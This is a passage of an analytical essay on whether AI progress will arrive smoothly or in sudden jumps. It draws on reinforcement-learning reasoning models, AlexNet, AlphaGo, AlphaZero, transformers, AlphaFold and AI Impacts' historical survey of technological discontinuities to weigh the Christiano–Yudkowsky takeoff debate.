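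The curve was quite predictable when the recipe was stable. Khatri and colleagues fitted it to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of one run and accurately predicted the next 50,000. But that is only a twofold extrapolation, whereas OpenAI predicted GPT-4's loss with a ten-thousandfold one.

They also found that different recipes have different ceilings, and that a recipe that looks better in a small experiment can end up worse in a large one. Many details changed only how quickly a model approached its ceiling. So reinforcement learning improves models smoothly while developers keep the recipe fixed, much as pretraining does, but changing the recipe can move the ceiling.

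Progress that is smooth during training may still look sudden to outsiders. In its R1-Zero experiment, DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning directly to a pretrained model, and the model's score on a mathematics contest rose from 15.6% to 71% over thousands of training steps. DeepSeek's engineers could watch the score rise, but everyone else saw only the finished model. Byrnes's scenario of a single decisive training run would repeat this pattern on a larger scale.

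Developers may also have been able to increase reinforcement learning unusually fast because they started with so little of it. Epoch AI estimates that reinforcement learning for o3 used about 10% as much computation as pretraining. A slide from the launch of Grok 4 in July 2025 implied about 100% for that model. Going from 10% to 100% multiplies reinforcement learning by ten but less than doubles total training computation. After that, developers can increase reinforcement learning only as fast as their whole computing budget grows.

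*METR time horizons now 10x year* therefore predicts that progress will return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. The philosopher Toby Ord was similarly cautious in 2025. He estimated from OpenAI's graphs that it takes about 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning to match the gain from letting a model use 100 times as much computation on its answers. Epoch's index had not slowed by June 2026, so if the easy gains did run out, something else had replaced them.

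### What each side can take from it

The addition of reinforcement learning was a fair test of the view that AI progress is smooth, and the view mostly held up. The new method started at about the old one's level, as Alexander expects, and progress then sped up, as in Christiano's account of how a new method overtakes an old one. Rivals also caught up quickly, so OpenAI did not gain a lasting lead from its discovery. DeepSeek-R1 came out four months after o1-preview and scored four points higher on Epoch AI's index.

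Anyone who extended the old trend line in September 2024 would have badly underestimated the models of 2026, because the rate of improvement rose by between 40% and 200%, depending on the measure. This is evidence against Alexander's other view, that a new method will probably improve at a similar rate to the old one.

Byrnes can reply that the paradigm hardly changed, since every reasoning model begins as a pretrained language model. Reinforcement learning depends on this starting point, because a model that never solves a problem gets no reward to learn from.

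Some direct evidence suggests that reinforcement learning mainly brought out abilities the models already had. In 2025, Yang Yue and colleagues compared pretrained models with versions further trained by reinforcement learning. The trained versions did much better when each model had one attempt per problem, but the original models solved at least as many problems when each had hundreds of attempts. Later that year, researchers at Nvidia found that much longer training could produce solutions the original model never found, so this limit is probably not permanent. Yue's results still suggest that much of the first reasoning models' ability came from pretraining.

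Yudkowsky could count the result in his favour. A fairly small step away from GPT-3 and towards systems like MuZero roughly doubled the rate of progress, and a system that relied on reinforcement learning from the start might depart from the old trend by much more. That worry is reasonable, but a doubling is far less abrupt than the takeoff he predicted.

The result is good evidence about changes that build on existing models, which include most of what AI companies are likely to try next, but it is much weaker evidence about a learning algorithm that starts from scratch. Reasoning models competed from the start with the language models they were built from, and developers then spent many months increasing the computation and improving the training recipe. A system of the kind Byrnes describes might skip both stages.

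## What happened at earlier changes of method in AI

Developers added reinforcement learning to language models that already worked well. Some earlier changes of method went deeper, as when researchers replaced hand-written rules with learned ones, or one network design with another. Most of these changes applied to only one task each, but they resemble the kind of change Byrnes expects more closely than adding reinforcement learning does.

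### Image recognition

From 2010, researchers entered programs in a yearly contest based on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. A program made five guesses at what each photograph showed, and the judges counted an error if all five were wrong. The best error rate was 28.2% in 2010, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet*, and about 25.8% in 2011.

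In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered AlexNet, a neural network with many layers, and cut the error to 16.4%, or 15.3% with a version trained on extra images. Every other team got at least a quarter of the images wrong.

AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* estimates that AlexNet's jump equaled three years of progress at the earlier rate when measured by error rate, four years by its logarithm, and six by its reciprocal. The last two are probably better measures, because cutting the error rate from 2% to 1% is much harder than cutting it from 50% to 49%. All three estimates are below AI Impacts' ten-year threshold.

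But the earlier trend comes from only two contests, between which the error rate fell by 2.4 percentage points. That is too little data to tell whether 2011 was a normal year. If normal progress were five points a year, AlexNet's jump on the raw error rate would shrink from three years to less than one.

The change in the rate of progress is clearer. By 2015 the winning ImageNet error rate was about 3.6%, having halved roughly every 16 months since AlexNet. At the 2010 to 2011 pace, each halving would have taken nearly eight years. Even allowing for the poor baseline, progress became several times faster, a much larger speedup than the one that followed reasoning models.

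AlexNet also fits Christiano's account of how new methods arrive. It was a convolutional network, a design that researchers had been using to read handwritten digits since the 1990s but that had long worked poorly on ordinary photographs. Convolutional networks overtook their rivals when large sets of labelled images and cheap graphics chips became available. Krizhevsky trained AlexNet on two of those chips in under a week. Christiano called AlexNet a prototype that caused a giant, fast change in people's views.

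### Go

Christiano and Yudkowsky argued longest about Go. In October 2015 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, the European champion, and the following March a stronger version beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world. Earlier programs had chosen moves mostly by playing out many semi-random games. AlphaGo added neural networks to identify promising moves and evaluate positions.

In 2021, Christiano worked out how far DeepMind's Go programs departed from the earlier trend. He measured strength in stones, the extra stones a weaker player receives as a handicap. Programs had improved by about one stone a year since 1980. The AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui was four or five stones stronger than the programs of 2012, so it was roughly on trend. DeepMind's best later program was about eight stones stronger than that version. After allowing for its greater computing power, Christiano put it five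 or six years ahead of the trend.

He then redid the sum in Elo points, the usual measure of strength in chess and Go, in which a lead of 200 points means scoring about 76% against the weaker player. The best program stood about 3,200 points above those of 2012, and the earlier rate was about 200 points a year:

3,200 ÷ 200 = 16 years of progress

16 − 5 years elapsed = 11 years early

Christiano thought at least two of those years came from the hardware the program used while playing. He also thought the ratings exaggerated the gap, because DeepMind had calculated them partly from games between its own programs. That brought him down to between seven and nine years, but he later settled on about ten as his best guess. (He called the program AlphaZero, though his figures come from DeepMind's 2017 paper on its immediate predecessor, AlphaGo Zero.)

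Yudkowsky distrusted handicap stones as a measure of progress in Go. He wondered how the history of chess would look measured in pawn handicaps, and worried that someone had searched the past for a measure that made AlphaGo look predictable. He still thought that going from strong amateur to top professional in four years was an enormous leap. Christiano replied that he was using a stone as a fixed number of Elo points, and that the graph showing progress of one stone a year dated from before AlphaGo. In any case, Yudkowsky's preferred measure made the jump larger, and Christiano accepted the larger figure.

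Yudkowsky's broader objection was that people can always tell a story afterwards about how normal an event was, but he didn't remember anyone in AI announcing a year beforehand that programs were about to beat Go professionals. Extrapolating the old trend would not have led them to predict this. On DeepMind's ratings, the trend implied that a program as strong as the one that beat Lee Sedol would arrive around 2021, five years later than it did.

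Even so, the eleven years did not come all at once. DeepMind's paper rates four versions of the program, which allows a separate calculation for each:

| Version | Date | Elo rating | Jump at the old rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | October 2015 | 3,144 | about 3 years |
| AlphaGo Lee | March 2016 | 3,739 | about 2½ years |
| AlphaGo Master | January 2017 | 4,858 | about 5 years |
| AlphaGo Zero | October 2017 | 5,185 | under 1 year |

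The record in Go looks more like a steep slope than a sudden jump, with gains of about 1,000 points a year for two years instead of 200. No single version was ten years ahead of the one before, but anyone who followed Go only through DeepMind's occasional announcements would have experienced the progress as a series of shocks.

Christiano attributed the jump to a large laboratory taking over from lone programmers, and added that even the first AlphaGo had taken much more engineering than any previous attempt at Go. Yudkowsky argued that AlphaGo broke the trend despite containing very little that was new compared with the AI of its time, so a small addition to known techniques can have a large effect. These views can both be true, since known techniques would have the most room to improve results on a neglected problem.

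### Chess

Chess is a useful comparison because DeepMind applied nearly the same method to it, and many more people had already worked on the problem. The Swedish Chess Computer Association rated programs on ordinary hardware from 1984 to 2023. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* found that the largest jump in these ratings up to 2018 was equal to four years of progress at the previous rate. It came in 2008, when the leading rating rose from 2,935 to 3,238.

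The association had introduced faster computers in the same year as a much better program, Deep Rybka 3. The average program on the list gained about 120 points then, so hardware explains a good part of the jump. The record hardly moved for the next five years, and by 2013 it was back near the old trend.

The Swedish list leaves out the most famous match in computer chess, in which IBM's Deep Blue, a machine with specially built chips, beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Kasparov was rated about 2,800. The best program on the list was then rated 2,418, and none reached 2,800 until 2004. Deep Blue was therefore roughly seven years ahead of home computers, mostly because of its hardware, though a single six-game match is a rough guide to its strength.

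In December 2017, DeepMind announced that AlphaZero had learned chess by playing against itself. Using thousands of specialised chips, it went from random moves to the level of Stockfish, the strongest conventional program, in four hours. It then won 28 games against Stockfish, drew 72 and lost none. That score corresponds to a lead of only about 100 Elo points, or two years of progress for Stockfish, which was improving by around 50 points a year. DeepMind had used a year-old version of Stockfish, so AlphaZero was about one year ahead of the latest version. AlphaZero also ran on more powerful hardware.

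A training run can thus go from useless to superhuman in an afternoon, as Byrnes fears, and still finish only slightly above the best existing system. The old method also kept up for a while. Two years after AlphaZero beat Stockfish, Stockfish's developers reported that version 11, which still judged positions by hand-written rules, was 150 Elo points stronger than the version that lost.

Stockfish's developers then adopted neural networks themselves. Shogi programmers, who work on a Japanese relative of chess, had designed a small network that recalculates only what each move changes, which makes it fast enough to run on an ordinary processor. The Stockfish developers used it to judge positions but kept their own search for good moves. According to the September 2020 announcement of Stockfish 12, this network accounted for most of the improvement, and the program would typically win at least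 ten times as many pairs of games against version 11 as it lost.

Stockfish 12 was 130 Elo points stronger than the previous version, according to the chess journalist Doggers in *Stockfish 12 Released, 130 Elo Points Stronger*. Stockfish's developers later put their average progress from 2016 to 2021 at about 80 points a year. At that rate, the gain was about a year more progress than expected in the seven months between versions. But that average includes the neural network's own contribution. Measured against the slower progress before the network, the jump is about two years.

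The record rating on the Swedish list did not jump. It rose by 44 points in 2020, a little less than in an average year, and by only 13 over the next three years. Nearly all games between top programs end in draws, so ratings near the top can barely rise, and the list may understate the gain. Even so, developers replaced the way the best chess program judges a position without any large break in its progress, and finished in 2023 by deleting the hand-written rules. They could do this because the new method fitted into the old program, much as Greenblatt expects a new method might fit into language models.

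### Transformers and LSTMs

The transformer changed how networks handle text. An LSTM reads one word at a time and carries forward a running summary, while a transformer can look back directly at every earlier word. Christiano guessed at a threefold gap in efficiency between them, and Yudkowsky asked whether the gap closed at larger scales. Later measurements suggest that it widens with scale, at least for LSTMs of the old design.

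In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) fitted a formula to published results for 231 models from 2012 to 2023. They estimated that switching to a transformer improved results as much as using 7.2 times the computation, with a 95% range of 3.3 to 45.7. Better algorithms were halving the computation needed for a given result about every eight months, so the switch was equivalent to nearly two years of algorithmic progress.

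Developers were also doubling the computation they used about every six months. Together, the two trends doubled *effective compute* (computation adjusted for better algorithms) roughly every three and a half months. At that rate, a 7.2-fold gain amounts to only ten months of progress, about the same as the jump from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to o1-mini.

Ho and colleagues also checked whether the rate of algorithmic progress had changed. When they split their data at the start of 2017, the year the transformer was introduced, algorithms improved noticeably faster afterwards. Splitting it at other years made little difference, and they had too few results to detect anything but a drastic change. They concluded that the evidence for a drastic speed-up was not strong.

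Their main formula assumed that the transformer's advantage was about the same at every scale. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* by training small LSTMs and transformers of several sizes. The transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM at a modest level of accuracy and 29 times as efficient at a higher one. Extending the two curves gave an advantage of about 77-fold at 2017 computing budgets and 352-fold at 2023 budgets, though the 2023 figure is for an early version of the transformer.

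By contrast, when Gundlach and colleagues tested improvements made to transformers since 2017, they found that each raised efficiency by about the same factor at every scale, and most by less than a factor of two. In their reconstruction, the switch from LSTMs to transformers accounts for 72% of all efficiency gains up to 2023, measured on a logarithmic scale. They describe algorithmic progress as less steady than smooth trends suggest, with long periods of small refinements between rare changes of architecture.

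If an invention such as the transformer helps more at larger scales, and companies increase their computation steadily, its benefits appear gradually. Efficiency relative to LSTMs then keeps rising even if nobody invents anything else, although the same models would show no improvement over an ordinary transformer. Part of the smooth algorithmic progress of the language-model era may therefore have come from one large invention whose benefits grew as companies used more computation.

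A similar invention would produce its gains sooner today, because the large clusters already exist. At the trend rate of growth in effective compute, a gain of 7.9 times equals about ten months of progress, and a gain of 352 times equals about two and a half years. Researchers testing the idea on a small cluster would see something like the smaller gain, and might not recognise its importance. The later jump, on a large cluster, would still be far short of ten years of progress.

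The large figures are uncertain. The biggest network in the experiments had 29 million parameters, so the estimate for 2023 is a very long extrapolation, and a small change in the slope of the LSTM curve would change it a lot. Researchers have also spent years learning how to scale transformers and hardly any time learning how to scale LSTMs.

Better designs can close the gap between LSTMs and transformers. In *xLSTM Scaling Laws*, Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025) compared transformers with the xLSTM, an updated LSTM that some of them had helped to develop. Across 672 training runs, with models of up to seven billion parameters, the xLSTM predicted text better for the same amount of computation at every scale they tried. Christiano had bet that careful fixes would let LSTMs keep up for longer. The xLSTM goes well beyond the fixes he had in mind, since it borrows much of its layout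 from the transformer, but the result suggests that some of the transformer's lead came from the effort researchers put into improving it.

One of the transformer's main practical advantages is that it can process all the words of a passage at once during training, which made it much easier to spread a training run over thousands of chips. None of these comparisons captures that advantage, and Ho and colleagues accept that their figure may understate the transformer's importance as a result.

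### Protein structure

A protein is a chain of smaller molecules, called amino acids, that folds into a particular shape. Working out the shape in a laboratory can take months or years, so biologists have long wanted to predict it from the order of its amino acids. Since 1994 they have tested their methods every two years in a contest called CASP, using proteins whose shapes are known but not yet public. The main score runs from 0 to 100 and reflects how many amino acids a program places close to their true positions.

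In 2016 the best programs scored only about 40 on the hardest proteins, after a decade of little clear progress. DeepMind's AlphaFold reached a median of 58.9 in that category at CASP13 in 2018. At CASP14 in 2020, AlphaFold 2 reached 87.0 in the same category and 92.4 across all proteins. Biologists informally regard a score of about 90 as comparable to a laboratory result.

The first AlphaFold was less of a break than it seemed. The next two teams in 2018 also used deep learning and scored 52.5 and 52.4, so the record would have risen by about 12 points without DeepMind. AlphaFold's lead over them equaled roughly one more year of progress at that pace. AlphaFold 2 was much further ahead of its rivals. Its typical error in placing a protein's backbone was about 1 ångström, less than the width of a carbon atom, while the next best method's was 2.8 ångströms.

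The size of AlphaFold 2's jump depends almost entirely on the trend used for comparison. It gained 28 points in two years. The record had risen by about nine and a half points a year over the previous two years, and at that rate the result came only one year early. If the older trend is assumed to be one point a year, it came 26 years early. AI Impacts keeps the old trend after one surprising result, which would favour the larger figure, but almost any progress can look like decades of progress when compared with a nearly flat trend.

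Yudkowsky counts AlphaFold 2 as evidence for his side. It shocked people in the field even though they had already seen the first AlphaFold, and he thought DeepMind had succeeded by combining many ideas whose precedents were scattered around AI. He also pointed out that AlphaFold 2, unlike the first AlphaFold, was good enough to start replacing other ways of finding a protein's shape. But DeepMind's lead did not last long. By July 2021, after DeepMind had outlined its method, a university team had built RoseTTAFold, which came close to AlphaFold 2's accuracy.

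### How often records improve by a large step

These cases are famous partly because they were surprising, so they say little about how common large steps are. Erdil and Sevilla (2023), in *Power-Law Trends in Speedrunning and Machine Learning*, looked at a much broader sample of 1,552 record improvements on 435 machine-learning benchmarks, up to November 2021. They measured each improvement by how much it changed the odds of an error, and modelled its size as

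log(size of improvement) = α + β × log(t) + random variation

where t is the number of the improvement in the series. They found that β was about −0.57, so the fourth improvement on a benchmark is typically a little under half the size of the first. The random variation is large. For a given benchmark and point in the series, the middle 95% of improvements cover a range of about 54-fold from smallest to largest.

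They concluded that an improvement ten times the size of recent ones happens at most once in fifty. AlexNet's step was a bit less than five times the one before, so it was not exceptional by that standard. But researchers follow hundreds of benchmarks, so even at that rate tenfold steps would not be very rare. There could be up to about 30 among 1,552 improvements.

Erdil and Sevilla's estimate covers the size of steps but not how many years early they came, and it does not separate new methods from refinements of old ones. It also leaves out changes in the rate of progress. They first developed the approach on speedrunning, in which people compete to finish video games as fast as possible. They noticed a few records that had been improving slowly and then began improving faster, but had too few examples to model this.

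### Whether prior investment predicts the jumps

| Change of method | Measure | Level jump | Slope afterwards | Earlier work on the problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, 2012 | ImageNet error | 3 to 6 years, from a very short trend | Several times steeper | Small academic teams |
| AlphaGo to AlphaGo Zero, 2015–17 | Elo | About 10 years in total, at most about 5 in one step | About five times steeper for two years | A few individual programmers |
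| AlphaZero at chess, 2017 | Elo, from one match | About 1 year | No clear change | Decades of work by companies and volunteers |
| Neural evaluation in Stockfish, 2020 | Elo, from direct matches | 1 to 2 years | No clear change | The same |
| Transformer, 2017 | Effective compute | About 10 months, or nearly 2 years on the higher estimate | Possibly steeper | Large companies and many academics |
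| AlphaFold 2, 2020 | CASP score on the hardest proteins | 1 to 26 years, depending on the trend | Much steeper from 2016 to 2020 | About a hundred academic groups |

The comparison between Go and chess is the best evidence for Christiano's theory. The same laboratory used nearly the same method for both games, but the gain over earlier programs was around ten years of progress in Go and one year in chess. Volunteers had been testing every proposed change to the chess program Stockfish over tens of thousands of games since 2013, so few easy improvements were left for AlphaZero. Part of the difference may instead come from chess itself, because the best programs were already close to perfect play.

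Protein structure is harder to explain by crowding. Biologists had competed publicly for 24 years on a problem that drug companies cared about, and DeepMind still beat them by a wide margin. Christiano could answer that a hundred small groups can't compete with one large team of engineers with plenty of computing power, so crowding is better measured by money than by the number of people. That is reasonable, but he would be choosing the measure after seeing the result, which is what Kosoy warned about. Nobody has compiled figures for spending in each field before its jump, and six cases would be too few for a serious test even if someone had.

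A sudden increase in resources fits these cases better than neglect alone. DeepMind put far more engineering into Go and protein structure than either field had received before, and IBM did something similar for chess with Deep Blue. The transformer produced a smaller jump, and it came from Google, which was already spending heavily on language. A sudden shift of money to a new paradigm is therefore the most likely cause of a jump.

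## How often technologies jump, and whether jumps come with new methods

Six changes of method within AI are too few to estimate a rate of jumps. Other technologies have a much longer history, and researchers have used it to estimate how often progress jumps. Fewer have tried to estimate how often it jumps when the method changes.

### The ten largest clear jumps

The largest collection of cases is AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which Katja Grace and three other researchers expanded until 2020. They examined 38 trends in about 21 areas, including the heights of buildings, the speed of aeroplanes and the energy of particle accelerators. They measured each jump in years of progress at the earlier rate, and called it *robust* if the earlier trend was clear enough that the new result fell well outside any reasonable continuation of it.

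Twenty of the 38 trends had at least one jump of more than ten years, and twelve had at least one robust jump of more than 100 years. There were 14 such robust jumps, but they came from only ten events, since one event can move several trends. For example, the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic set one speed record for carrying passengers and another for carrying bombs.

| Event | Record it broke | Years early | Size of the step |
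|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | Over 1,000 | 5-fold |
| The ship *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Ship size | About 400 | 5-fold |
| First Atlantic telegraph cable, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 | About 50-fold |
| Second Atlantic telegraph cable, 1866 | The same | 1,335 | About 80-fold |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude | 227 | 6-fold |
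| First non-stop Atlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing the Atlantic | 351 | 4-fold |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Length of a bridge span | Over 100 | 2-fold |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power for a given weight | About 7,000 | Over 2,000-fold |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of sending a weapon across the Atlantic | About 500 | 35-fold |
| The superconductor YBa₂Cu₃O₇, 1987 | Highest temperature of superconduction | 140 | 3-fold |

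Most of these trends had been improving very slowly, so a fairly modest jump could put a technology centuries ahead of its trend. Six of the ten jumps improved the record by a factor of between two and six. METR's time horizon doubles every seven months on its long-run trend, so a sudden sixfold rise would put it only about 18 months ahead. A jump proportionally as large as the one from chemical explosives to nuclear weapons would put it about six and a half years ahead. A jump as large as any of the others, except the telegraph's, would put it less than four years ahead.

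### Rates per trend, per year and per record

The 14 large, robust jumps give very different rates depending on how one counts. About 32% of the trends had at least one. The average trend had 0.001 a year, or one every thousand years, and 1.4% of new data points were such jumps.

The first two figures differ so much because many of the trends run for centuries. A trend with a 0.1% chance of jumping each year has about a 26% chance of jumping at least once in 300 years. AI Impacts also gives a rate of about 0.02% a year across all the years it studied. This rate is lower still because a few trends include thousands of years with hardly any records.

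For a fast-moving field, the choice between years and records matters a great deal. If each year or each record has a chance p of being a jump, then over n of them:

chance of at least one jump = 1 − (1 − p)^n

Fifteen models in succession held METR's time-horizon record between February 2019 and November 2025. The chance of a large jump in that time was about 0.7% if counted by years, or about 18% if counted by the 14 improvements. Neither figure really applies to AI, because no task is long enough to show a 100-year jump in METR's time horizon.

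The share of progress that came from jumps may be a more useful measure. In the average trend, large, robust jumps accounted for 14% of all progress, close to Christiano's guess of a tenth for algorithms.

### How the choice of trends affects the figures

All these rates come from trends that looked likely to jump. AI Impacts collected about ninety suggestions from friends, social media, a cash bounty and image searches for abrupt-looking graphs, then studied some of those with usable data. The 32% is therefore best read as a loose upper limit for similar trends in general.

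Other choices lower the figures. The researchers studied some trends only over short periods. They did not count the first appearance of something as a jump, or measure jumps at data points with fewer than two before them, since these have no trend to depart from. The robustness test also removes jumps in patchy records, such as a 1784 balloon that was more than a thousand years ahead of the earlier trend. These exclusions probably affect new methods most, because a new method often does something nobody had been measuring.

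The assumed shape of the trend can matter just as much. The *Great Eastern* was 400 years early if one expects ships to grow exponentially. But Royal Navy ships had been growing faster than exponentially, along a curve that would have reached infinite size around the late 1860s. Measured against this curve, the *Great Eastern* was only 11 or 13 years early, and all 17 jumps that AI Impacts found in the size of naval ships disappear.

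Jumps were most common in measures that captured only part of what people wanted. Sixteen trends tracked a single feature of a product, such as the size of a ship, and had 73 of the 88 jumps of more than ten years. Six trends tracked roughly how well a product did its main job, and had two jumps, neither large. This fits Christiano's claim that progress is smoother on things people are trying hard to improve. But six trends is a small sample, and four of the ten events in the table were records for crossing the Atlantic or sending messages across it, which people cared about a good deal.

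### A survey that did not start with likely jumps

The forecaster Nuño Sempere tried to avoid this selection problem by using a list made without jumps in mind. He took 50 technologies from Wikipedia's list of histories of technology, including candles, condoms and nuclear weapons. He read briefly about each one and judged whether its progress had ever jumped. His answer was yes for 19, maybe for 13 and probably not for 18. He considered 12 of the jumps big, a rate of 24% across the 50 technologies.

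Sempere then guessed that about a third of the big jumps would pass AI Impacts' stricter tests. That leaves four technologies out of 50, which he rounded to 10%. Excluding printing, the first big jump came an average of 88 years after the technology began, counting from 1750 for technologies older than that. He therefore put the yearly chance of a jump at about 1% for a technology that will jump at some point, and 0.1% for one picked at random.

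For AI, he raised the estimate to a 30% chance of a large, robust jump at some point, and about 2% a year if AI is the kind of technology that jumps. He raised it partly because he thought GPT-3 might have been a discontinuity, and he said the adjustment came from his forecasting experience rather than a principled method.

A researcher from AI Impacts replied that the 32% is the share of strong candidates that survived careful checking, while Sempere's 24% is an estimate of how many technologies are strong candidates. The two surveys had eight technologies in common. Sempere had classed seven of them as big jumps, and AI Impacts had found large, robust jumps in three, so his guess of a third was about right or slightly low.

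Sempere thought that 24% might overstate how often a single technology jumps, because an entry as broad as robotics contains many technologies and only one of them has to jump for the entry to count. To check this, he split his list into broad and narrow entries, and found big jumps in 24% of each.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, thought 24% was reasonable for the whole history of a field but doubted several of the 12 cases. Petroleum use soared after 1850, but that happens whenever a better product replaces a worse one. A better test is whether heating a home or travelling a long way suddenly became much easier. Radar improved very quickly during the Second World War, but governments were putting enormous effort into it. The MOSFET, the type of transistor used in modern chips, was at first slower and less reliable than its rival.

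Shah put the chance of a jump in AI below 5%, before allowing for the possibility that his whole way of thinking was wrong. One reason was that the jump would have to come when AI reaches roughly human level, not just at some point in the field's history. He also pointed out that many people had worked on AI for decades, that nobody could name a likely cause of a jump, and that the jump Yudkowsky expects is much larger than Sempere's examples.

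The point about timing is good if jumps happen at random, but weaker if AI can reach human level only through a new method, as Byrnes believes. In that case, the change most likely to cause a jump would come at the time that matters.

### AI Impacts' conclusion about AGI

In *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (2018), AI Impacts examined 11 arguments for a jump near AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do roughly everything people can do) and found none of them compelling. It saw no good reason to put the chance of a jump above the "extremely low base rate" for all technologies, though it considered the question open.

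One argument for expecting a jump in AI is that intelligence might depend on a single simple algorithm, so whoever discovers it would get most of the benefit at once. AI Impacts replies that people have discovered many simple things, yet large jumps have been rare. Anyone making this argument therefore has to show both that intelligence is unusually simple and that simple inventions tend to cause jumps.

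Another argument for expecting a jump is that developers could copy the first AGI onto huge numbers of machines within days. Copying can make an existing jump much more important, but it does not create one. All software can spread this way. A company can put a new audio player on millions of computers very quickly, but each copy replaces a player that was only slightly worse.

A third argument is that a technology could improve smoothly until it crosses a threshold and suddenly becomes far more valuable. AI Impacts replies with the example of a gun that is a hundred times more useful if its bullets travel faster than 500 metres a second. If existing guns reach 100 metres a second, manufacturers will spend up to nearly a hundred times as much to pass the threshold. Bullet speed then jumps, but the new gun is so expensive that buyers get little more for their money than before. Nuclear weapons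 seem to fit this pattern, since they were a huge leap in power relative to weight but not clearly relative to cost. The reply is less reassuring if the danger from an AI system depends on what it can do rather than on whether it is good value.

AI Impacts wrote this when it had verified only about five jumps of more than ten years of progress. By 2020 it had found ten events with large, robust jumps and 53 with smaller or less certain ones. That year Grace wrote that jumps were more common than she had thought, though still not that common. Several of the replies, including the one about simple discoveries, rely on jumps being very rare, so they are weaker than they were in 2018.

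### How often a new method brings a jump

A rate of jumps across all progress mixes new methods with improvements to old ones. According to *Quick Nate/Eliezer comments on discontinuity*, the main disagreement is about whether progress in early AGI will be driven by existing systems moving up their own curves or by new systems on much steeper ones. The relevant rate for a change of paradigm is how often a new method's first record is far above the old trend.

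AI Impacts did not calculate this, but a rough answer is possible because its cases include at least 17 new methods:

| What happened | New methods |
|---|---|
| Large, clear jump | Stone pyramids, the Atlantic telegraph, aeroplanes over the Atlantic, nuclear weapons, intercontinental missiles, ceramic superconductors |
| Jump from an unclear trend | Balloons, the V-2 rocket, Eli Whitney's cotton gin |
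| Faster progress without a large, clear jump | The printing press, jet-powered cars, argon flash lamps, AlexNet |
| Neither | Radio, optical fibre, penicillin, breech-loading rifles |

Six of the 17 suggested new methods, or about a third, brought a large, clear jump, compared with 1.4% of all new data points. That is about a 25-fold difference. One third is too high for new methods in general, because people mostly suggest methods that attracted attention. But the 1.4% is also too high, because it comes from trends chosen as likely to contain jumps. Given the size of the gap, a new method is probably much more likely to cause a jump than an ordinary improvement.

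A jump doesn't require a new method, however. Three of the ten events came mainly from building something much bigger. The engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel designed the *Great Eastern* to carry far more passengers than it ever attracted, and the German army built the Paris Gun largely to frighten Parisians.

**Level jumps.** Over a thousand years, chemical explosives had become about four times as powerful for their weight, which is two doublings. Nuclear weapons added 11 more doublings at once. They used newly discovered physics and needed a minimum amount of material to work at all. Scientists also didn't realise such a bomb was possible until it was already worth an enormous project to build one.

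The Atlantic telegraph was a huge advance only for short messages. In 1858 the first cable took 16 hours to carry 98 words. At that speed, a message of more than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship. The cable failed after about a month, and it took another eight years to lay one that lasted.

Telegraphs, aeroplanes and rockets all existed for years before they could cross an ocean. The Wright Flyer's top speed in 1903 was about 30 miles an hour, roughly the average speed of the fastest liner in 1909. If it had been able to cross the Atlantic, it would have been only about six years ahead of ships. But aeroplanes could not fly that far without stopping until 1919, and by then they were four times as fast as any liner. Missiles are a more extreme case. A missile is unpowered for most of its flight, so it has to travel at about 7,000 knots to cross the Atlantic. The first to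 cross was therefore bound to break the speed record by an enormous margin.

Someone could have predicted this by following the speed and range of rockets, but not by following only the record for crossing the Atlantic. This supports Christiano's view that anyone who watches both methods can anticipate the change. In AI, the equivalent of range might be reliability, or the ability to work for a long time without help. A new method that lacked it could improve at everything else for years without setting any records, then set several at once.

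A superconductor carries electricity with no resistance, but only below a certain temperature. Until 1986, the record temperature had been rising by 0.41 kelvin (degrees above absolute zero) a year, and physicists thought their theory ruled out anything much above 30. That year, researchers found a ceramic that superconducted at around 30 kelvin. The material was more surprising than the temperature, which was only 26 years ahead of the trend. The next year, a related ceramic passed 90 kelvin, a jump equal to 140 years of progress at the earlier rate. Progress then sped up to an average of 5.7 kelvin a year, a rate at which the same jump would have taken only about ten years.

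Jet-powered cars increased the rate of progress even more. The land speed record had recently been rising by 1.8 miles an hour each year, and soon after the first jet car it was rising by 164 miles an hour each year. But the new records came so close together that none was ten years ahead of a straight line through the whole history. Treating the slow and fast periods as separate trends gives four jumps of 12 to 25 years.

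Fifteen of the 38 trends had at least one sharp change in their rate of progress, and in 14 of those a change coincided with a jump. Grace called this a quick observation that somebody should check. If it is right, a jump in AI would also be a warning that progress was about to speed up.

Between 1840 and 2015, engineers moved from telegraph wires to telephone lines, coaxial cables, microwave links and optical fibre. AI Impacts multiplied how much information a link could carry by how far it could carry it, and found no jump in that measure equal to more than ten years of progress at the previous rate. The total capacity of cables under the Atlantic also grew smoothly, even as optical fibre replaced copper.

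Shah was not entirely convinced by the telecommunications result. AI Impacts had compared the data with a curve whose growth rate increases over time, and he said he would not have chosen that curve before seeing the data. The result also depends heavily on the measure. The Atlantic telegraph is one of the largest jumps in the collection, but it does not stand out when telecommunications progress is measured as capacity times distance.

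### Research on how technologies replace each other

In 2005, Ashish Sood and Gerard Tellis studied 14 technologies used for computer screens, printers, data storage and data transmission. They found that a new technology could start out better or worse than the old one, and that the lead changed more than once in some pairs and never in others. Performance also tended to stay flat for years and then rise sharply. Not every case fit the usual account they were testing, in which a new technology starts out worse than the old one, overtakes it once and stays ahead. Christiano expects a successor to deep learning to follow that usual pattern.

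This is evidence against assuming that the first version of a new method will be poor. But Sood and Tellis compared technologies on one feature at a time, such as a printer's resolution, and AI Impacts found most of its jumps on similar measures. An early laser printer could print sharper pages than its rivals and still be far too expensive for most offices.

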